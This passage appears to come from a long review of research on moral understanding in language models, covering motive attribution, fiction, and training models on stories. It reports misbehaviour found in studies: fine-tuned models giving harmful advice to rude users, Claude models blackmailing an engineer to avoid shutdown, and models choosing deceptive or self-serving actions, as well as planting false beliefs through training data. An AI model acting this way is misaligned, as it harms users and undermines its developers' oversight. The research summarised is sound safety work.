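In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for differences in how models represent kinds of moral concern. They used the same five foundations that Ramezani and colleagues had traced in children's talk, here called care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They computed a direction for each foundation by taking the average hidden state for scenarios about it and subtracting the average for other scenarios. They tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. The study covered 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, half of them base models.

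All five directions separated posts with the relevant moral content from posts without it in all seven base models, but only modestly. The two groups' scores differed by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, so they overlapped a great deal, even at the layer that separated them best. The separation was clearest for authority and faintest for loyalty. Loyalty was also rare in the recordings of family talk, but care and harm came first there by a wide margin, so the models don't simply reproduce the order in which children take up these subjects.

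Post-training changed these directions but did not create them. For example, it made care more distinct in one Llama model and all five foundations less distinct in one Qwen model. Yu and colleagues conclude that structured moral concepts can emerge from language alone. This supports the argument that text is enough, at least for learning what kinds of moral concern exist.

The study mainly compared moral scenarios with breaches of social norms, written in the same format, and found that models represented the two differently. This is compatible with the results of Liga and colleagues, who found no separate set of heads for reaching moral verdicts but did find that the hidden state contains information about which standard applies. A direction that separates scenarios about cruelty from scenarios about bad manners may also partly reflect their topics, since cruelty involves pain and bad manners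 often involve guests, so matched cases like the seatbelts are a stricter test.

Yu and colleagues found that steering a model along one of the directions raised or lowered its agreement with the corresponding items on a moral questionnaire, roughly in proportion to the steering strength, in 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation. Steering also shifted answers about political ideology and personal values, so the directions are not specific to morality.

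### Why did Dr Bauer report his colleague?

Judging an act often involves guessing at a motive. In one story, Dr Bauer learns that a colleague at his clinic, Dr Schmitt, has been billing an insurer for treatment he never gave. Dr Bauer either says nothing or tells the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. He might act from duty, to help others, to benefit himself or to hurt Dr Schmitt, but the story doesn't include his motive.

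*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two groups of 125 and 742 people who rated Dr Bauer's motives and character from 1 to 6. The models broadly agreed with people about which decisions reflected well on him, but disagreed about why he made them. The table shows how the average rating of each motive changed when he reported the fraud in any way instead of staying silent. The human figures come from the smaller group.

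| | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Helping others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Intent to harm | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought a doctor who reported the fraud was acting much more from duty than one who did not, but no more from a wish to help, and they suspected him a little more of wanting to hurt his colleague. Every model rated his wish to help higher when he reported the fraud. Averaged over the whole study, the models rated his wish to help 1.13 points higher than people did and his intent to harm 1.07 points lower. In four of the five models, ratings of intent to harm were also less closely related to ratings of his character than they were in people. These models would therefore predict people's overall verdict on a whistleblower roughly correctly but miss much of their suspicion that he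 meant harm.

The difference persists in newer models. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, put the same questions to Google's Gemma 4 12B and to four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. All of them rated a doctor who reported the fraud as more eager to help, less selfish and less hostile than people did. But Gemma rated a doctor who stayed silent lower than people did on duty and on helping others.

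### Internal readings and stated ratings

A model might attribute so little malice to Dr Bauer because it represents little malice in him. Or it might represent as much malice as people attribute to him but give a low rating, perhaps because post-training discouraged unkind remarks about people who report fraud. Only the second would be a reporting error. Wu and Shi tried to distinguish these possibilities in Gemma.

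They wrote 70 everyday events, such as a player telling a coach something, and gave each event four versions that stated different motives. They trained a probe for each motive on these texts. They then gave Gemma the story about Dr Bauer with one statement to rate, such as that he wanted to harm others. Just before Gemma produced its rating, they applied the probe to the hidden state and also recorded the probability of each number from 1 to 6. To compare the two, they converted both to one scale:

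position = (value − value for the opposite motive) ÷ (value for this motive − value for the opposite motive)

On this scale, 1 is the average for texts that state the motive outright, and 0 is the average for texts that state its opposite. The pairs of opposites are duty and intent to harm, and helping others and self-interest.

| | Told the clinic: internal | Told the clinic: rating | Told the authorities: internal | Told the authorities: rating |
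|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Helping others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Gemma's internal readings for self-interest and intent to harm were low, and so were its ratings. The researchers conclude that Gemma represents little malice in Dr Bauer and that its ratings reflect this. For duty and helping others, the ratings were much higher than the internal readings, and the researchers interpret the gap as virtue that Gemma adds when it answers. If they are right, Gemma's malice and virtue ratings differ from people's for separate reasons, and only the virtue ratings misreport what Gemma represents.

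The conclusion about malice has good support. When the story stated that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt, the internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. A sentence that gave him a reason for resentment, without saying that he acted on it, raised the internal reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20. So the probe could detect malice. However, the internal readings for intent to harm were slightly above the ratings. Wu and Shi count these gaps as no difference because the uncertainty ranges include zero. But the estimated gap for the report to the clinic was −0.12, at the very edge of its range of −0.12 to 0.06. A small amount of suppression remains possible.

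The evidence on self-interest is weaker. When a sentence made the two doctors rivals for a job, Gemma's rating of self-interest rose by 0.50, but the internal reading moved by only 0.03. The probe evidently missed a motive that Gemma's rating reflected. The probes were trained on texts that state motives outright, so they may be less sensitive to motives that a reader has to infer.

This could also explain part of the exaggerated virtue. If the probe for helping others tends to miss implied concern, the internal reading will be too low and the rating will look inflated. A sentence about patients at risk raised the rating by 0.27 but the internal reading by only 0.13. The evidence that Gemma exaggerates duty is somewhat stronger, because it rated Dr Bauer's sense of duty higher than that of characters explicitly described as acting from duty, and that comparison doesn't involve the probe.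 But when he reported the fraud to the clinic, people also rated his duty near the top of the scale, about as high as Gemma did. In that case, Gemma's rating is overstated relative to its internal reading, not relative to human judgement.

All the internal readings come from one story and one model with 12 billion parameters. The Claude models give similar ratings, but nobody outside Anthropic can check whether they do so for the same reasons.

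### Malice only when there is a reason

A rating scale for malice suggests the idea to the model, so Wu and Shi also used an open-ended test. It was based on a story about Stephan, an insurance employee whose colleagues had given customers misleading advice. In an earlier study, 201 people had explained in their own words why Stephan kept quiet or reported his colleagues. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version of the story.

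Between 8.5% and 16.3% of people's answers, depending on what Stephan did, mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues, compared with at most 1% of Gemma's completions. Adding a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge raised Gemma's figure to between 55% and 93%. With an equally long sentence about moving an armchair instead, it was 7% or less.

The model could describe spite readily but brought it up only when given a reason, while some people suspected it without one. Perhaps they had met colleagues who reported one another out of spite, which would fit the idea that social life teaches people about motives. Or people may vary more in what they suspect. Only about one person in ten mentioned malice, and models' judgements have repeatedly varied less than people's, so a model might leave out a minority view without misunderstanding anyone.

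The tasks also differed in that people answered an open question in German, while Gemma finished an English sentence that already contained "wanted to". This may be why Gemma mentioned duty in only 35% of completions when Stephan reported the advice to his company or the regulator, compared with more than 70% of people's answers. "Help the customers" follows "wanted to" more naturally than an obligation does. The wording seems less likely to explain the lack of malice in Gemma's completions, since "get back at them" would fit too.

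Wu and Shi also tried to correct Gemma's ratings of Dr Bauer by steering, but no single adjustment reproduced the human pattern. They subtracted the average hidden state for texts about duty from the average for texts about intent to harm, and added 0.88 of the difference to Gemma's hidden states. This raised the average rating for intent to harm to the human level, and self-interest almost to it, but it also made Gemma overrate his wish to help by even more. The duty rating hardly changed until they had pushed away from duty by 0.8 of the difference, and then it dropped steeply.

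Steering Gemma along the malice probe's own weights failed. Small pushes had almost no effect, and large ones left the model unable to answer with a number. The probe could detect malice in the hidden state, but its weights did not show how the model turned that information into a rating.

The story leaves Dr Bauer's motives open, so we can't tell whether any of this counts as misreading. People may be too suspicious of whistleblowers. But the models consistently represent someone who does the right thing as nobler than people do, much as GPT-4's numbers were skewed towards the ideal. The cause is unclear. The base version of Gemma did not show more internal malice than the post-trained one, which suggests that post-training didn't remove it, but the base version used the rating scale so poorly that the researchers could not compare the two properly.

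### Whether models keep fiction apart from fact

Models can usually label fiction correctly. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a model almost never called the Death Star real. There is much less evidence about how models represent fiction internally, and most of it concerns facts rather than morals.

Lampinen and colleagues trained a probe on true and false answers to basic questions, including "opposite day" examples so that it wouldn't just track what the model was about to say. They then gave Gemma 3 a conversation in which it appeared to discuss the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describe itself as a god. Afterwards, the probe scored false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones, while scores for general science questions were largely unaffected. This happened even though Gemma hadn't written the conversation.

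A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun changed the internal readings very little. A story about a language model that shared Gemma's name and became conscious changed them somewhat more, but much less than the conversations did. The researchers suggest that the model adapts its representations to the role it is playing. Gemma apparently kept fiction separate from fact when the text was clearly a story, but did this less well when the conversation cast it as a character.

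This is mildly reassuring about the novel with the likeable thief. Reading a chapter may leave a model's representation of the real world unchanged, but asking the model to speak as the thief might change it. However, the experiment used only two stories, and its questions were about the sun and machine consciousness. The researchers didn't test whether a story about an admirable thief changes how a model represents theft, or whether the model represents the novelist's opinion separately from the heroine's.

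Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested whether models have an internal category for statements that are neither true nor false. They trained probes with three labels on 16 models and found a third signal distinct from truth and falsehood. Their examples were about invented places such as Staakess, which no model could have read about, so the signal may mean that the model has never heard of something. Famous fictional characters are a different case, because models have read a great deal about them.

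Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used familiar fiction, such as the statement that Bikini Bottom, the cartoon home of SpongeBob, is in the Pacific Ocean. They retrained truth probes with such statements labelled as true and counted how many factually true statements the probes then classified as not true. Across 21 models, familiar fiction generally caused less disruption than made-up statements did. This doesn't show that the models represent fiction as fiction, because labelling the Bikini Bottom statement as true would also cause little disruption if a model represented Bikini Bottom much as it represents a real city.

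### Sarcasm as a tone of voice

The best evidence about irony inside models comes from a study of harmful behaviour, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on bad advice, for example about health or car maintenance, which made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They used a sparse autoencoder to find what had changed in the model. Among the ten features that most strongly controlled the harmful behaviour, they labelled one "sarcastic advice", one "sarcasm/satire" and one "sarcasm in fiction". Others responded to understatement and to descriptions of what not to do.

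The autoencoder had learned its features from pretraining text, so GPT-4o had probably learned something about sarcasm from such text. The researchers changed the model's behaviour by steering it along the features, so the features can influence what the model does. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that sarcasm features also became more active in four other models after similar training.

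Obviously wrong advice, such as telling people never to see a doctor, tended to activate the features for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate the one for understatement. One explanation is that absurd advice in the pretraining text was usually a joke, so sarcasm was the closest match. If so, GPT-4o had learned a sensible link between absurdity and insincerity, and training on bad advice turned that link into a tendency to give such advice.

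But these features often follow the tone of a long passage. They were most active on extended sarcastic advice, sarcastic quotations and requests for the assistant to be sarcastic. Priya's remark to Dan is four polite words with no sarcastic passage around them, and the researchers did not test anything like it. They also chose the features for their effect on harmful behaviour, not for telling ironic remarks from sincere ones.

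No study appears to have examined how models represent irony in a short exchange. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) applies probes to a related figure of speech. To study irony, researchers could give a model the remark "Thanks for your help" after a story in which Dan watched television, and again after one in which he washed the dishes. The remark would be the same in both, so any difference in the hidden state at its last word must come from the story. Copying activations from one run to the other could then show which components lead the model to interpret the thanks as a complaint.

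### Ideals and ordinary behaviour

There also seems to be no study of whether models internally distinguish a moral ideal from a description of what people usually do. The nearest work is on cultural norms. *The Culture Within* (2026) trained a probe to detect whether a model's answer would follow a norm given in the prompt. A probe trained on true norms generally also worked on norms that contradicted the real ones, so it had apparently learned to detect whether the model would follow the prompt rather than whether the norm describes how people live.

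Researchers could test whether a model represents ideals by training a probe to separate statements such as "most people keep their promises" from "people ought to keep their promises", then applying it to "a good person always keeps promises". They would need to check that the probe wasn't just detecting the word "ought", as many "moral" features were just detecting "morally".

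## Experiments that train models on stories

To find out whether stories change a model, researchers train it on stories and see how it behaves in conversations about something else. Its answers about a story can't show this, just as children in the honesty experiment could understand a story and still lie.

### What models say a story means

Good models do well when tested only on understanding. In *Lessons Without Borders*, Wu and Piper (2026) compared the morals that people and models draw from the same stories. They took Wikipedia's plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country and in a different language, and used software to translate every summary into all 14 languages. Three people wrote a one-sentence moral for each story in each language, which made 588 morals. Wu and Piper also had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller models write morals, telling each model to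 imagine being a native speaker who grew up in the relevant country.

To compare two morals, the researchers turned each into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated the cosine of the angle between the lists. Morals with the same meaning score close to 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. The average similarity was 0.43 between two people who had read the same story in the same language, 0.47 between a person and GPT-4o or Gemini, and 0.34 to 0.40 between a person and a smaller model.

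The best models' morals for the stories were slightly more similar to people's morals than people's morals were to one another. That doesn't mean the models understood the stories better, because an answer near the middle of a range is close to more of the others. If people's morals have an average similarity of 0.43, the average of many of them would have a similarity of about √0.43, or 0.66, to each person's moral. GPT-4o and Gemini scored well below that, so they are only a little nearer the middle than a typical person.

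The models' morals also varied less from language to language than people's did. For one story, 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals mentioned justice. For a Korean novel, GPT-4o wrote in Hungarian that selfless love matters more than survival and in Japanese that self-sacrifice can bring great love, while a reader in Germany concluded that fate takes strange paths. Wu and Piper had models sort all the morals by the values they expressed. The models' morals expressed security and benevolence more often than people's did, and power, achievement and pleasure less often.

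This looks like the pull towards the ideal in GPT-4's numbers, but the instructions may have caused part of it. They called for values widely accepted in the country, so an unusual moral would have gone against the instructions. However, the same instructions should have made the morals vary more between countries, so they don't easily explain why the morals varied less.

Readers in the same 14 countries consistently preferred GPT-4o's story morals to the ones people had written. A model asked for the point of a story would therefore probably give a sensible answer, though seldom a surprising one. The study used plot summaries, which usually leave out a narrator's irony and sympathies, so it doesn't show whether a model would detect that a novelist likes a character who steals but disapproves of the stealing.

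### What novels contribute

Developers have trained models on tens of thousands of novels. To isolate what novels contribute, Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, compared two versions of BERT, an early Google model that learns by filling in hidden words. One was trained on Wikipedia and the other on Wikipedia plus about 7,000 novels, many of them romance and fantasy. The novels significantly affected how the model generated characters, and Roland and So conclude that fiction mainly gives models the ability to make up plausible people.

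BERT is very small by current standards and doesn't hold conversations. But an assistant is also a kind of character, since post-training teaches a model to write the lines of a helpful AI that answers questions. So what a model learns about made-up people might affect how its assistant behaves.

### A helper who takes revenge

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests this possibility directly. The researchers had a language model write short stories with only human characters, in which one person asks another for advice about something ordinary, such as planning a trip. In most of the stories, both people are polite and the advice is good. In the others, the person asking for advice suddenly insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice.

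The researchers then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by giving the finished model a short extra round of training on 6,000 of these stories. Each example paired a user's request for a story with the story as the assistant's answer. The requests mentioned neither insults nor harm. Afterwards, another model played users who wanted advice on 12 new problems. Some users stayed polite and others turned rude halfway through. In one conversation, the fine-tuned model gave careful advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, but after the user insulted the model, it recommended bypassing the breaker.

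| Training | Harmful advice to polite users | Harmful advice to rude users |
|---|---|---|
| No stories | 0% | 0.3% |
| 6,000 stories, none with a harmful helper | 0% | 0.9% |
| 6,000 stories, 100 with a harmful helper | 0% | 16% |

The 100 stories made up only 1.7% of the set. The rate rose further when a third of the stories contained a harmful helper.

GPT-4.1 can't have been repeating memorised phrases, because the insults and bad advice differed from story to story and the 12 problems were new. Another possible explanation is that a model withdraws good advice to please an angry user. Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese model, did this even before it had seen any stories, but GPT-4.1 hardly ever did it without the harmful stories. The researchers found a similar pattern when they used a fixed script for the user's messages.

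### A dislike that nobody mentions

In another *Story Imprinting* experiment, the helper never does anything wrong. Some stories are about spreadsheets and others about comforting someone after a loss. In every story, the helper gives good advice and never states a preference. Only the narration differs between versions. In one story, somebody asks Reese for help with a spreadsheet, and Reese's fingers stop at the keyboard as though the air had thickened. Reese then says "Absolutely" and explains the steps correctly.

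The researchers fine-tuned each copy of Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories of a single version, then asked it to choose between a spreadsheet task and a comforting task. The last column shows each copy's choices between two kinds of task that weren't in the stories: solving puzzles, and recommending books or films to suit someone's mood.

| Narration | Chose spreadsheets over comforting | Chose puzzles over recommendations |
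|---|---|---|
| No stories | 36% | 38% |
| No sign of a preference | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets and dislike comforting | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets and like comforting | 16% | 32% |

This result also bears on how models interpret what people say. Reese's answer sounds willing, but the description suggests reluctance, just as Priya's thanks are warm even though her evening was not. A learner that took the words at face value would have concluded that Reese was happy to help. Kimi-K2.6 evidently picked up the attitude behind the words, even though the stories conveyed it only through text.

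However, the hints were easier to interpret than Priya's remark. The stories in each version all leaned the same way, whereas Dan has only one sentence to go on. In addition, a language model wrote the narration and may have used signs of reluctance that other models recognise easily.

### Which characters have the most influence

A collection of stories contains many characters, and a model can't behave like all of them. To test which ones influence the model, *Story Imprinting* gave different kinds of character different harmless quirks. In one set of 8,000 stories, hearing the word "don't" makes helpful characters start talking about bees and dismissive characters start talking about crows. The study also trained models with the bees and crows swapped, in case one was easier to learn.

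After training, Kimi-K2.6 showed the helpful character's quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. The gap narrowed to about 30% against 20% when both characters were polite but one gave help and the other asked for it. When the researchers instructed the model to be dismissive, it switched to the dismissive character's quirk, so it had learned both quirks. They call this the affinity effect, meaning that a model playing a role takes on traits mainly from characters who resemble that role.

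Post-training doesn't seem to create the effect. The researchers also trained a base model on the stories and used a few lines of example dialogue to set up either a helpful or a dismissive speaker. Each speaker mostly showed the quirks of the characters it resembled.

The effect extended to moral opinions. In another set of stories, one character argues for putting either future generations or people alive now first. The character also has a cup or sweatshirt from a university, which plays no part in the argument. When trained on stories in which characters with items from elite universities such as Yale defended the future, GPT-4.1 favoured the future in 54.8% of its answers to open questions about moral priorities. This fell to 21.1% when those characters defended the present, and was 27.5% when the universities were assigned at random.

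A careful reader wouldn't use a sweatshirt to decide a question in moral philosophy. Prestige sometimes impresses human readers too, but the researchers doubt that GPT-4.1 was deferring to it, because earlier work found that a source's credibility made little difference to what models learn from invented documents. They suspect instead that the model represents its assistant as similar to people from prestigious universities.

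In another test, though, training on thousands of debates affected GPT-4.1 more than which side wore the elite universities' sweatshirts. When the model chose between pairs of imaginary charities, it picked the future-focused one 16.3% of the time before training and 69.2% after training on stories that assigned universities at random. The rate was 71.8% when the elite characters argued for the future and 44.8% when they argued for the present.

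### Machines in the training text

In preliminary tests for *Story Imprinting*, AI characters did not influence the assistant significantly more than human ones, even though a model might seem more likely to take on traits from characters who resemble it. But other researchers have found large effects from text about AI.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only what the training text contained about AI. They generated millions of documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice, and made them about 1% of the text. In some documents the AI is aligned, meaning that it acts as its developers intend, while in others it is misaligned and might deceive its developers or resist being shut down. The documents were written as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, science fiction passages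 and film summaries.

The researchers tested each model by telling it that it was an AI and offering it two courses of action. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The figures below show how often each base model chose the misaligned action. Some questions came from articles whose scenarios the documents also covered, and others from textbooks that the researchers had kept out of the documents.

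| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary text, most discussion of AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Ordinary text plus misaligned AIs, throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| The same, added in the last tenth of training | 67.2% | 59.8% |
| The same, added in a short round at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% |
| Ordinary text plus aligned AIs, throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% |
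| The same, added in the last tenth | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| The same, added in a short round at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| AI discussion removed, aligned AIs added throughout | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| The same, added in the last tenth | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| The same, added in a short round at the end | 2.8% | 1.5% |

A model that chose at random would take the misaligned action half the time, so 45% and 51% could both come from models with almost no preference either way. The figures below 10% and above 65% are much harder to explain by random choice. They also show that a small amount of text at the end of training can have a larger effect than ten times as much text spread throughout training. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat each run with different random starting points, so small differences between the rows mean little.

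Post-training weakened the effect but didn't remove it. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained throughout on text about aligned AIs. Even the model trained throughout on text about misaligned AIs did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early training on examples of bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later.

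Most of these documents discussed AI directly. Tice and colleagues also tried stories with plots. They added a kind AI companion to out-of-copyright novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, and wrote nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous character that the model later had to play. Both reduced misaligned choices much less than the documents did. Much of the text in novels describes scenery and other characters, and a story about a loyal AI on a raft may teach a small model little about whether to deceive its developers.

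### Stories about good machines

Anthropic had more success with fiction. In earlier tests, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional company to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Teaching Claude Why* that the model treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. Its expectations about AIs probably came largely from science fiction. This explanation fits the results of a similar test about sabotaging cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

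If the explanation is right, Claude had recognised the genre. The company and the engineer were in fact invented. The danger is that a model might also treat a real company's emails as fiction.

When the researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution together with stories about admirable AIs, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated how the character thought and felt, and none were specifically about blackmail. The benefits of the constitution documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

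The narration may explain why these stories helped when the rewritten novels did so little, since a story can include a character's reasons as well as its actions. In a related experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations much like those in the tests. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%, but it fell to about 3% when the answers also discussed the assistant's values and ethical reasons.

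Still, the researchers say that they don't know what makes such stories work, and that any stories about kind AIs might have the same effect. They compared models trained on the stories with models that skipped that stage, not with models trained on the same amount of unrelated fiction. Anthropic's models are also larger than those of Tice and colleagues, which could explain some of the difference between their results.

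### Keeping fiction apart from fact

A model might copy characters because it has stopped distinguishing fiction from reality. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* includes a test of whether training damages that distinction. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B whether various things were real or fictional, and compared the probabilities of the two answers:

p = P("real") ÷ (P("real") + P("fictional"))

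The researchers used 24 well-known fictional names, such as Hogwarts and Wakanda, and 24 they had made up, such as a mineral called orrenite. They paired each with something real of the same type. They then repeated the test on 25 copies of the model, each trained on 10,000 documents that asserted one false claim.

| | Original model | After training on a false fact |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known fiction | 0.002 | 0.063 |
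| Real counterparts | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Newly invented names | 0.008 | 0.343 |
| Real counterparts | 0.946 | 0.963 |

The original model distinguished fiction from fact almost perfectly. Training made it worse at this, but mainly for names it could not have seen before. One explanation is that reading thousands of articles that confidently presented something untrue as fact made the model more likely to accept other unfamiliar things, while everything it had already read about Harry Potter kept it from accepting Hogwarts as real. The training documents were written in forms such as news articles and textbooks, so the result doesn't show what reading novels would do.

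Labelling a text as untrue often doesn't prevent the damage. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on documents that opened by stating that they were synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. When asked directly, the models easily recognised that such documents were false, yet training on them still strengthened the models' belief in the false claims. The warning weakened the effect only for wildly implausible claims. The models did not take on a belief when they treated it as a role to play.

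Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) report that models learn claims labelled as fictional as if they were true, and that training on conversations flagged as malicious can make a model behave maliciously. These are errors of learning rather than interpretation, since a model can understand a label and still learn the claims or behaviour it warns against.

Reviews, encyclopedias and fans all discuss most famous fiction as fiction, which gives a model much more evidence than a label alone. A commenter on *Negation Neglect*, a post about the work by Mayne and colleagues, proposes a harder case, in which the singer Ed Sheeran wins an Olympic medal in a widely copied novel and nobody ever writes that he didn't. A model might then report the medal as a fact.

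### Whether copying a character is a misreading

GPT-4.1 learned to write stories in which friendly helpers turn harmful after an insult. To predict those stories well, it had to learn that such helpers behave this way, which was true in the stories. In conversation, it again had to write the lines of a friendly helper who had just been insulted, and it turned harmful there too. *Story Imprinting* explains this by saying that the model's internal state after an insult is similar in both settings. On this account, the model understood the stories correctly.

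A story about a vengeful helper gives an assistant no reason to take revenge, so the assistant's new disposition to do so is an error of learning, even if training by prediction should produce exactly that disposition.

According to a rival account, the persona selection model, a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects one of them as the assistant. Later training gives the model evidence about what that character is like. The results in *Story Imprinting* fit this account less well, because stories about other people are not evidence about the assistant, and no familiar type of person responds to "don't" by talking about bees.

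A short research note, *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, tests the related idea that the model simply predicts what its character would say. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on documents saying that Qwen3 believes something false. If the idea were right, the model should have adopted the belief. It did so moderately when the belief was harmless, but much less when the belief could harm a user. It didn't adopt the belief at all when the researchers put the same information in the prompt. So predicting the character seems to explain only part of the model's behavior.

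As Roland and So explain, the literary theorist James Phelan thinks that human readers follow characters as people with their own aims while remembering that somebody invented them for a purpose. Someone who reads about a murderous computer can therefore learn that the author fears such machines. A model misses this warning if it treats the story as an example of how computers behave.

None of these experiments varied the author's attitude while keeping the events the same. Researchers could train one model on stories whose narrator condemns the vengeful helper and another on stories whose narrator admires him. If both became equally harmful, they would have learned from the character and ignored the author. The spreadsheet experiment gives some hope that the two models would differ, because the narration alone changed what the model preferred. However, models copied malicious conversations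 in spite of a warning, which is evidence against this.

The experiments also did not test people. Children, too, may learn more from characters who resemble them, which is one explanation for why some stories about princes failed to make children more honest. Until somebody compares models with people on similar material, the affinity effect is not evidence that a social childhood protects readers from it.

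### A few thousand stories and a whole library

The stories in these experiments are very unlike the fiction in pretraining data. They are short, have almost no plot, and repeat one pattern thousands of times. Pretraining data includes stories about helpers who take revenge, helpers who forgive, and many characters who never help anyone, along with readers' arguments about all of them.

In *Story Imprinting*, simple quirks persisted when the researchers added ordinary chat, but the base model picked up characters' quirks much more weakly when they mixed the stories with text like that used in pretraining.

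Later training can also undo what a model has learned. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small Llama model on about 3,000 documents that linked compassion for animals with good results. It scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, against 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text, so the comparison favours them. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. Tice and colleagues used far more text, spreading about five billion tokens for each set of documents through pretraining, and their effects lasted through post-training.

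One novel with a charming thief, among tens of thousands of others, is therefore unlikely to change a model much. A genre that repeats the same pattern, such as stories in which a computer turns on its makers, is closer to what the experiments used. The drop from 45% to 31% when Tice and colleagues removed discussion of AI is consistent with such stories having some influence. But their filter also removed technical writing and news about AI, so we can't tell how much of the drop was due to stories.

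## Experiments that change the feedback a model receives

If models misread moral text because nobody responds to them the way people respond to a child, then giving them such responses should reduce the misreading. Nobody seems to have tested this with moral irony and a realistic social partner. The closest large experiments compare base models with their post-trained versions. These versions differ in more than feedback, and the ratings used in post-training come from judges who take no part in the conversation.

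### Learning to take a hint

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, gave models 600 short exchanges in which an indirect reply means yes or no. In one, someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the other person answers "I wore gloves." A model got this exchange right if it gave a higher probability to the text ending in "which means no" than to the same text ending in "which means yes".

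People averaged 86%, and guessing would give 50%. The base models scored between 51% and 61%. BlenderBot, fine-tuned on conversations, scored 53%, so that training seemed not to help. The best models had been fine-tuned on a wide variety of individually written instructions, which seemed to help a great deal. GPT-4, one of these, scored 82%.

However, these models differed in size and in many other ways, and several developers kept their methods secret. The fairest comparison is between two 52-billion-parameter models from Cohere. With no worked examples, the base model scored 58.5% and the instruction-tuned model scored 60.2%. With five examples, they scored 65.1% and 75.4%, respectively. Fine-tuning may therefore have helped mainly by making the model better at identifying the task.

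Base models no longer score so low, either. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, and base versions of OLMo 2 scored between 70% and 76%, while GPT-3, which is many times larger, had scored 58%. The OLMo 2 models evidently learned part of the skill from better pretraining, without any ratings.

Yu and colleagues also tracked the skill across training stages, using a harder task. In one item, a colleague asks "Are you going to the gym?" and gets the reply "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model has to explain what the speaker intends and why they might prefer this reply to a plain yes. GPT-4.1 scored the explanations out of ten against reference answers that GPT-4o drafted and three people approved.

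Base models with seven or eight billion parameters averaged about 6, and versions that had also been through preference training generally scored 8 or more. In head-to-head comparisons, the OLMo 2 7B trained to imitate example answers beat its base version 73% of the time, and the version that then had preference training beat the imitation-only version 80% of the time. For the largest OLMo 2, however, the base version beat the imitation-only version 57% of the time.

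The second step is the best evidence here that feedback improves how models read implied meaning. But post-training also teaches models to write clear, complete explanations, which score higher on this test. Two people who marked a sample mostly agreed with GPT-4.1's marks, though clear writing may have swayed them too. The test also doesn't score irony separately from other indirect replies.

### Explanations and bare answers

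In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) compared feedback that gives only the correct answer with feedback that also explains it. They trained three models of one to two billion parameters to interpret indirect replies, such as answering "Can you make a cake?" with "Can birds fly?" Some copies learned only whether each reply meant yes or no, while others also learned short reasoning that led to the answer. GPT-4o-mini wrote the correct reasoning. For preference training, which also needs wrong answers, a linguist wrote 50 templates of mistaken reasoning, such as treating the reply as irrelevant.

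The table shows average F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that counts "yes" and "no" replies equally.

| | Before training | Bare answers | Answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
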